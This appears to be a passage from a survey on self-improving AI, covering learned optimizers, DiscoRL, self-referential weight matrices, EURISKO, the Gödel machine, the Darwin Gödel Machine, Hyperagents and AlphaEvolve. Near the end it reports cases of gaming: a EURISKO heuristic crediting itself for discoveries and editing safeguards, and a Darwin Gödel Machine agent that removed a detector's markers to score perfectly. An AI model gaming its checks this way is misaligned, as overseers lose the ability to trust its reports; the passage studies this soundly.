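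Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no case in which training produced a new strategy. One experiment chained several problems together so that each answer fed into the next. Models that had seen chains of two learned to handle chains of three to five, but models that had seen only single problems did not improve, although they had every skill the individual parts required. This result conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used one small model, one artificial task and at most 1,000 training steps, so their failure to see new strategies is only weak evidence about long training on varied problems.

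DeepSeek's experiments also suggest that what a model has seen before matters. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 72.6% after imitating solutions written by R1, without any reinforcement learning of its own. R1's solutions gave it strategies that the first model had not found, or had not learned to use as well.

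Part of the dispute comes from how people define a new strategy. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so in principle no strategy is absent from the base model. Suppose a method requires six unusual choices and the base model makes each with a probability of 10%. The full method then appears about once in a million attempts, and a group of 16 answers will almost never contain it. But if training on easier problems rewards each choice separately, it may raise each probability to 90%, and the full method will then appear in 53% of attempts. This can be described as only making existing choices more likely, but in practice the model can now do something it could not do before.

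Learning to select among existing search procedures already changes how a system searches. A model that has learned to work backwards on one type of problem and forwards on another has a different search procedure, even though nobody edited its code. The evidence that models can invent new procedures is weaker and depends on long training, suitable problems and a starting model that occasionally succeeds.

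### The operations and code that people supply

Training can change a written search only within conditions that people set. For R1-Zero, they chose the network's layers, the update rule, the checker and the questions. They also limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so the original limit had apparently restricted the search the model was learning.

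A model sometimes needs information it cannot get by reasoning, such as a fact in a document it has never seen. In most systems that retrieve documents, the model writes a query, and a fixed program chooses how to search and how many documents to return. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes that program itself. The program can combine five operations: finding documents by matching words, finding them by similar meaning, merging ranked lists, removing duplicates, and reranking documents by relevance to a question. It can also use loops and conditions, and only what it prints is added to the model's text.

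Kim and colleagues used GRPO to train the models on two sets of questions, with rewards for correct answers. They then measured how often the models' answers exactly matched the accepted ones, averaged over seven sets of questions. They compared models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Operations available | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| Search by meaning or words | 47.8% | 49.1% |
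| All five | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| All five, plus program mutation | 51.5% | 53.1% |

The larger model gained more from the full set of operations than the smaller one. Even before training, it wrote more programs that matched words or reranked results. In one comparison, the smaller model stopped reranking almost immediately, while the larger model tried it, stopped for a while and eventually used it in nearly every attempt. Kim and colleagues suggest that the smaller model dropped reranking before training could reward it enough. Similarly, GRPO cannot reinforce a backtrack that no trace in the group contains.

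The training questions, as well as model size, influenced how the models searched. When the smaller model trained only on questions that usually need one document, it searched mainly by meaning. When its training also included questions that need several documents, it learned to match words and rerank almost everywhere, including on the simpler questions. The examples in the instructions also affected which operations it tried first. The instructions already recommended gathering many documents and then reranking them, so people supplied part of the strategy as well as its components.

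Program mutation, in the last row of the table, helps the model find combinations of search settings it rarely tries. At step 200, a separate program took searches that had done poorly, kept their queries, and varied the search type, number of documents and use of reranking. Its rules allow at most 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 variants for each set of queries. The program ran variants, kept those that found enough evidence and trained the model on them, and then GRPO resumed. The smaller model immediately improved by 1.6 percentage points on one of its two sets of questions like those used in training and by 2.1 on the other, and the lead grew by the end of training.

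The model thus learned to assemble its own search procedures, but it could not add a sixth operation. Its instructions forbade importing code or defining functions, and the mutation program followed human-written rules. The harness also stayed fixed, although agents in other systems rewrite theirs.

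## Training the update rule itself

Training can teach a language model to backtrack sooner or to combine search operations in new ways, but the training itself uses a fixed update rule that programmers wrote. A system with a fixed rule may learn more slowly than it would with a better one. Experiments with very long training show that the system can also stop learning almost entirely.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

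In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned from 1,200 images to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The classes changed, but the tasks did not get harder. In the early tasks the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some step sizes it did worse.

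Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases old skills. The problem can also arise when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, improved at walking for about 3 million training steps. Its performance then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

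Inside these networks, many units had become inactive or nearly identical. Gradient descent has trouble reversing either change. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and the unit stays inactive. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes such traps mathematically as restricted sets of weight settings that the gradient never points out of.

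Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps gradient descent but regularly replaces the least useful units. It measures a unit's usefulness by a running average of

|output| × sum of |outgoing weights|.

A unit that outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. It doesn't replace new units for a while, because they start with a score of zero. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

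With this change, the networks kept learning on the ImageNet tasks. The robot kept improving when the change was combined with a small penalty on large weights. On ImageNet, the penalty alone also preserved plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks. The same networks could therefore have kept learning, but the original update rule stopped them. However, people found the remedy and chose the measure of usefulness and the replacement rate.

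Larger networks lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. In most of the models, the early cycles helped, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began after about

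T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

turns, where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling the size of a model thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

This prediction goes well beyond the sizes tested, and the effects were small. In the largest model, the early improvement was just over 1.5%. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Abrupt changes may still make the loss worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is less serious when tasks change gradually.

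### How an outer loop trains an optimizer

Researchers could train update rules instead of continuing to repair them by hand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an evolutionary process also changed the learning procedure, and to a 1991 demonstration by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that a learning rule can have its own parameters.

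A modern learned optimizer replaces the formula U with a small neural network. For each weight of the network being trained, the small network receives the gradient and other information, such as running averages of past gradients, and outputs a change to that weight. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

An outer loop trains the optimizer's parameters. It picks a task, uses the optimizer to train a new network on it, and measures the loss the network reaches. It then adjusts the optimizer so that later training runs reach a lower loss. Each training run therefore serves as one example does in ordinary training.

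Long runs make this difficult, as the one-parameter example shows. Its best weight is 3, and each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 8γ, where γ is the step size. After N steps, the loss is

4(1 − 8γ)^(2N).

With γ = 0.24, each step multiplies the distance by −0.92, and after 100 steps the loss is about 0.0000002. With γ = 0.26, the factor is −1.08, and the loss is about 19 million. The derivative of the loss with respect to γ is almost zero on one side of 0.25 and enormous on the other. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this derivative, which contains a product with one factor for every training step. Over thousands of steps, such a product can easily vanish or explode.

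Evolution strategies, the method behind AlphaZeroES, reduce the problem of abrupt changes in the loss by estimating the gradient of its average over nearby settings, which varies more smoothly. The estimate is still noisy, and improving it takes more training runs. Updating the optimizer partway through a run takes less computation, but simple versions of this favour update rules that lower the loss quickly, even if the final result is worse.

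### VeLO and its successors

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest attempt so far, trained an update rule using evolution strategies and complete training runs. Training the rule took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI processors running for a month). In this rule, a tiny network computes the change to each weight. A larger network sets the tiny network's parameters based on a whole group of weights, the current loss and how much of the run remains.

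Metz and colleagues compared VeLO on 83 small test tasks with Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradients. They tuned Adam's step size for each task and left VeLO untuned. VeLO was faster on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. It had also learned, without a programmed schedule, to take larger steps early in a run and smaller ones near the end.

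VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It fell behind hand-designed optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. When it took over a partly trained network from another optimizer, the loss jumped immediately, because the outer loop had always started VeLO on networks with random weights. Such an outer loop also does not reward an optimizer for preserving plasticity, since it never tests whether a network can go on to learn something else.

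Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one task, which used a graph network, but on ImageNet its training loss was more than twice Adam's. VeLO was not faster overall. Users also have to specify how many steps a run will last, and this number needed tuning. On one task VeLO reached the target in time only when given a shorter length, and on another only when given the full length.

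More recent learned optimizers take much less compute to train. One, µLO, diverged early when *PyLO* (2025) tested it on image models over 150,000 steps, probably because its outer training had used only short runs. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) achieved better results by giving the optimizer less to learn.

| | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of outer training | About 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours |
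| Tasks in outer training | Thousands of varied tasks | Four tasks with 8×8 images |
| Longest training run | 200,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| What the outer loop minimizes | Loss at the end of a run | Average loss during a run |
| Step size | Learned | Chosen by the user |

Celo2's network mainly determines the direction of each update, and hand-written code scales the result to a standard size. Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, that rebalances the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. With this scaling and rebalancing, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its outer training. Celo2 outperformed VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and was competitive with Muon.

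*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) extends the outer training to longer runs. The resulting version of Celo2 beat Muon on smaller models. At 1.3 billion parameters it clearly improved on the original Celo2, but Muon still had the lowest loss. So learned optimizers can now compete with good hand-designed ones, but they don't consistently beat the best. They became reliable partly because people went back to controlling the step size and other choices that VeLO had learned.

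### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

An update rule for reinforcement learning determines both what the network should learn from its experience and how far to move the weights. AlphaZero's designers chose its training targets, game results and visit counts, by hand. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiscoRL, a system that learns which targets to set.

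In DiscoRL, the agent outputs action probabilities and several other predictions, some with no meaning assigned in advance. A second network, the learned rule, takes a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and produces a target for each output. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. An outer loop trains many agents in different games and adjusts the second network so that agents trained on its targets earn more reward. It calculates these adjustments by differentiating through a limited number of the agents' updates.

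The rule learned from 57 Atari games scored higher on those games than existing methods, including MuZero. That comparison favours the learned rule, because the outer loop had used the same games. The rule also outperformed existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels, which is a stronger result because the outer loop had not used those games. A version learned from a wider range of environments did better still on other tests. Finding the Atari rule took about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary training runs.

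DiscoRL is the best evidence so far that a learned update rule can outperform rules that experts wrote. People still decided that the rule would work by setting targets, and they wrote the gradient step toward those targets and the procedure that trains the rule.

### A matrix that changes itself

Learned optimizers and DiscoRL keep the learner and its update rule in separate networks, and the rule's parameters stop changing when outer training ends. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) combines the learner and the update rule in a single weight matrix, W, that keeps changing while the network is in use.

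For an input x, the matrix produces an output y and three signals that control its next change: a key k, a query q and a number β. The key and query go back through the matrix:

y, k, q, β = Wx

current = Wk, target = Wq

W_new = W + σ(β) × (target − current) × k.

The function σ turns β into a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update moves the matrix's response to the key from its current value towards the target. The rule uses no gradient at this stage. The matrix can learn from labels or rewards only if it receives them as part of its input.

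In the smallest case, the input is one number and W is a column of four, which produce y, k, q and β. Let W be (0.5, 1, 2, 0) and the input 1. Then y is 0.5, the key k is 1, the query q is 2 and β is 0, which gives a learning rate of 0.5. W's current response to the key is (0.5, 1, 2, 0), and the target is its response to the query, (1, 2, 4, 0). Adding half the difference, (0.25, 0.5, 1, 0), to W gives the new matrix, (0.75, 1.5, 3, 0).

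If the input is 1 again, the output is now 0.75, and the key and query have changed to 1.5 and 3. The next update therefore raises the first entry by 0.84, compared with 0.25 the first time. The first update changed both the matrix's output and its next update. Repeated updates like these would soon grow out of control. The full system prevents this by passing the key and query through a function that makes their entries positive and sum to one. It also uses a separate learning rate for each of the four parts of the matrix.

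Irie and colleagues tested whether the matrix could learn new image classes from a few labelled examples. They assigned the labels to the classes at random in each test, so the network had to learn them from the examples. They compared the self-referential matrix with DeltaNet, a similar network in which one set of weights, fixed after training, rewrites another. With five examples of each of five classes, the matrix classified 61.4% of images correctly and DeltaNet 62.7%. When the images switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs, the matrix classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly and DeltaNet 50.4%.

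In another experiment, a single agent learned six ProcGen games. On new levels, it scored 20.0 with the self-referential matrix, 18.6 with DeltaNet and 15.3 with self-modification switched off. Changing weights during use clearly helped. The further benefit of letting the matrix change its own update rule was small, about the size of the variation between runs.

A matrix that learns in this way can also forget earlier tasks. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023), a self-referential network learned one image task and then another. After the second, its accuracy on the first fell to about 20%, no better than guessing among five classes. The outer training had rewarded it only for learning each new task. When the researchers also rewarded it for remembering the first task after learning the second, the learned update rule preserved its performance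 on both tasks.

In a standard test, a network learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time, without seeing earlier examples again, and then has to recognize all ten. Ordinary gradient descent reached 19.5% accuracy because it retained little beyond the last pair. The self-referential network reached 84.3% after outer training on sequences of five tasks made from other handwritten characters. The best competing method, which also used meta-learning, reached 79.0%.

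On two sets of harder images, the network reached only 68.3% and 61.5%, even with a pretrained vision model. Hand-designed methods that use such models scored between 81% and 88% on more difficult versions of the same tests. The learned rule had trouble with some kinds of images even when learning only one task, which suggests that its outer training was too narrow.

The matrix can change all its entries, but it cannot change the equation that updates them. Gradient descent also trains the starting matrix, by differentiating the final errors through the whole sequence of changes the matrix makes to itself. Every new sequence begins from that starting matrix, so the system does not build on the learning methods it developed in the previous one.

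### Removing the outer optimizer

Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that self-reference adds nothing to what a network can represent if ordinary training sets its starting weights. A large enough network with fixed weights and a memory could store the changing matrix there and carry out the same updates. In their view, self-reference becomes useful when there is no outer optimizer, because the network then has to set all its weights itself.

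Fitness monotonic execution starts with a randomly initialized self-referential network and lets it run and modify itself. The program stores the resulting versions and gives those with higher average rewards more running time, during which they modify themselves further. No gradient or random mutation changes the weights from outside.

In one task, only one of two levers gave a reward. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose that lever. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best version, worked equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing. This suggests that selection had favoured networks good at improving themselves, as well as networks good at balancing.

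A hand-written program still selects the versions, sorting them into groups by reward and picking from the better groups exponentially more often. People also chose the tasks, the rewards and the update equation. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that one could call this selection a minimal outer optimizer. Their experiments were very small, and the best networks balanced the pole for only about 100 steps.

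### In-context learning as an update rule

If a network with memory can represent the same learning rules as a self-referential one, ordinary training might produce such a rule without any special equation. In 2016, Duan and colleagues showed how with RL², in which a recurrent network receives each observation together with its previous action and reward, and keeps its memory across several attempts at the same task. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the weights over many different tasks. The trained network can then learn a new task in context, because its memory records which actions led to reward. In simple gambling tasks, it learned about as well as algorithms experts had designed for them.

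A network trained like this has learned a way of learning. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in context. They used a simplified form of attention that multiplies each example's value by how well its key matches the query, then adds up the results.

Suppose the input contains two examples of a rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the result for 3. One way to answer is to start with a weight of 0 and take a gradient step on half the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction is 3. Simplified attention can make the same prediction by using the inputs as keys, the answers as values and 3 as the query: 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. A second layer can take another step and raise the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

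Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on many such problems behaved almost exactly like this construction. Some with more layers learned a variant of the update rule that worked better than plain gradient descent because it also transformed the inputs between steps.

It is much less clear that large language models learn from examples in this way. They use a more complex form of attention, and they train on ordinary text instead of a series of regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that the two responded differently to the order of the examples. Order often changes a language model's answer but doesn't affect a gradient step on a whole batch.

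A language model may also use examples to recognize a task it already knows. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. A model learning the task from those labels should have done much worse. But when Wei and colleagues later reversed the labels, large models often followed the new ones, while small models largely ignored the change. Larger models thus seem better able to learn an unfamiliar rule from their input, but this doesn't show that they do so by anything like gradient descent.

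## Programs that rewrite their own code

VeLO, DiscoRL and the self-referential matrix all learn by changing numbers inside code that people wrote. A program can also change its own code, and it doesn't need a derivative. It proposes an edit, runs the edited version and keeps the edit if the result is better. An edit can replace an average with a maximum, or add a rule that no setting of the existing parameters could produce. But most random edits break a program, so this method needs a good source of proposals as well as a reliable test.

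### EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that looked for new mathematical concepts. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, describes how a large set of heuristics (rules of thumb) guided AM towards promising topics and experiments, and other heuristics judged how interesting the results were. AM eventually stalled, apparently because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

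Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as another subject to explore. *The Nature of Heuristics* explains that this subject suits a computer because a program can record and inspect its own behaviour, whereas in molecular biology somebody has to carry out the experiments it proposes. Greiner's *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) lists heuristics, representations, and control and inference procedures among the things EURISKO could generate and then use.

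EURISKO became known for winning a national tournament in 1981 of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson wrote that it designed its fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports three experiments that applied EURISKO to microelectronics and produced some novel designs and design rules.

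Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had worked because mathematics is closely related to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. Small edits to Lisp code often produced meaningful mathematics. For example, a short Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then applying the same test to the remaining items. If AM deletes the check on the first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the concept of number.

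The same kinds of edits almost always made a good heuristic useless or harmful. Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as its conditions and its actions. Changing one slot then usually produced a heuristic that at least made sense. EURISKO's ability to modify its heuristics depended on this human-designed representation.

EURISKO also had trouble judging its own changes. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he finally made a small core of the code impossible for them to edit. Ren and colleagues add that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand.

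Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. We similarly can't tell how much self-modification contributed to EURISKO's tournament win without a comparison against a version whose heuristics stayed fixed.

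### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, written in formal logic, that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and its goal. Before it makes a rewrite, it must prove that

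expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

Utility measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The right-hand side includes any better rewrites that the machine might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting would not be better. The proof search is part of the machine's software, so the machine can rewrite it too.

Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a test-running tool to a program that writes software with a language model. The tool might help, but it might also hinder a model that works better with a different tool. A proof that it helps would need axioms describing the model's billions of weights and the tasks the program will meet. If those axioms were wrong, the proof would be little evidence that the tool helps.

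Self-rewriting programs also face limits in principle. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some beneficial rewrites may be impossible to prove beneficial, and the machine would have to reject them.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In blog posts from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that earlier optimization processes had improved their products but barely changed their own underlying mechanisms. Natural selection produced brains, but those brains did not redesign natural selection. People accumulated knowledge and developed better ways of finding it, such as experimental science, but their brains kept the same basic design. An AI that could rewrite the code it thinks with would be able to improve its own underlying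 mechanism, and each improvement could help it find the next.

The argument depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose an improvement of one unit helps the system find another of r units, which leads to one of r² units, and so on. If r is 0.5, the improvements add up to two units and the process fades out. If r is 1.1, the tenth follow-up is 2.6 times as large as the first improvement, and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to fade out or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

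Yudkowsky's argument explains why access to the deepest level could matter, but it doesn't establish that r would exceed 1. EURISKO could edit the rules that guided its search, and it still stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of the bad options. His contrast with earlier optimizers also has exceptions. Sexual reproduction, for instance, evolved and then changed how evolution searches.

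### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof. It begins with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this program, but the model's weights stay fixed. An archive stores the starting agent and every later version that can still edit code.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The probability of choosing an agent is proportional to

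1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where s is the share of test problems the agent solved and n is the number of its working offspring. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely tried as parents. An agent that solved 50% of problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved 20% and has no offspring gets about 0.047, so the system still picks it about half as often.

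A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then examines a problem the parent failed to solve and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts ten problems as a basic check, and if it passes, it attempts another 50. On the more expensive benchmark, the best agents attempt 200 in total. An agent that scores lower than its parent can still join the archive, because a later edit may build on it.

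After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real Python software, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful edits improved the harness. For example, one change let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. The agent also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

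Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a subset of the benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

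The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit left the system with only a poor agent to start from. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents.

The system gained 19 points on SWE-bench even when the starting agent made every edit, so most of the improvement did not require agents to become better at editing. Letting each new agent edit itself added another 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, which is more direct evidence that the agents had become better at changing themselves.

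That 11-point difference is uncertain. On a test of 200 problems, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by three or four points. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full run also cost about $22,000, while the run in which the starting agent made every edit cost about $10,000.

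The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of that benchmark's problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the Polyglot agent's edits probably made up for weaknesses that the newer model did not have.

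### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could become better at improving itself because both its test problems and its self-edits were programming tasks. In most other fields, such as writing poetry, an agent that gets better at the task doesn't necessarily get better at editing its code. The instructions for diagnosing failures also stayed fixed, and people had written them specifically for coding agents.

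In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the improvement procedure into the code that the system can edit. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. Its task agent does the work the system is tested on, and its meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent can read earlier versions and their scores. Its first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

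The experiments covered four kinds of work: coding (the Polyglot benchmark), predicting whether conferences had accepted AI research papers, writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each method was run five times, and the reported results are medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagent's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the hyperagent was not designed for coding.

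The table gives scores on test tasks the agents had not seen, after each system had worked on paper review and robot rewards together for 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with diagnosis adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
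| Hyperagents without the archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 71% | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. An agent that accepted nearly every paper scored 49%, so the full system's 71% is best compared with about 50% for guessing and 63% for an existing human-written reviewing program. The full system scored higher than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result suggests that an editable meta agent can replace the work of adapting the system by hand.

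In the robot task, agents practised writing rewards for walking forwards. In the final test, they had to write rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

The meta agents also developed tools for their own work, including a record of scores and a memory of what earlier versions had tried. In one run, a version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent noted that the previous edit had made that version too lenient, then wrote explicit grounds for rejection into the next one.

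### Whether better improvement methods carry over

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used mathematics grading, which they had kept out of the earlier runs, to test whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents developed on paper review and robot rewards, stopped the meta agents from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. They also transferred each part separately.

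| Part carried over | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit, so the system had learned something about how to improve agents in general. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. The starting accuracy was again zero because of the answer format, so part of the 63 points came from fixing the format. A human-written grader scored 67%.

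In a longer test, the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems that began with the transferred hyperagents reached 64%, and those that began from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the learned methods gave the system a head start, but the experiment does not show that they raised the level it could eventually reach. When the system started from the hand-written grader and a transferred meta agent, it improved accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

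A smaller experiment also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random choice. In every run they developed rules that added a bonus of the form

w · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

to an agent's score, where N is the total number of offspring, n is the agent's own number and w sets the size of the bonus. Monte Carlo tree search uses nearly the same term. The language model had probably met this formula in its training data, so the hyperagents may have recalled it instead of inventing it. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had written. None of these differences was statistically significant.

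Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and tests may be responsible, and they do not claim to have shown accelerating improvement. They also counted rounds rather than computation, so some versions may have used more model calls than others.

### What each system can edit

| System | Can edit | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and their representation | A protected core of code; Lenat's role as judge |
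| Gödel machine (theory only) | All its software, including the proof search | The hardware; the need to prove each rewrite from the current axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools, instructions and workflow | Model weights, diagnosis step, tests, archive and selection rule |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tests, task data, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the selection rule |

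People have a practical reason to prevent agents from editing the tests that score them. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents on whether they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, much as EURISKO's heuristic had gained credit for discoveries it had not made. An agent can still exploit weaknesses in a fixed test, but it cannot rewrite the test to approve its own edits.

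Some later systems change how they judge agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's long-term promise from its descendants. This addresses a weakness in choosing parents by their own scores, since an agent that solves many problems may be poor at producing better agents. They also describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which evaluators evolve with the agents in controlled stages. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly shown that it keeps improving its ability to improve.

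### AI that speeds up the training of AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but its developers left this out because training takes so much computation. Companies that train large models have begun to use AI for parts of that work, and nearly all the figures on the results come from the companies themselves.

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which uses its Gemini language models to improve programs. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. The models propose edits, the evaluator scores each new version, and a database stores promising versions for later edits to build on. The evaluator and the unmarked code stay fixed.

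Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because that code took up only a small part of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which the company said recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

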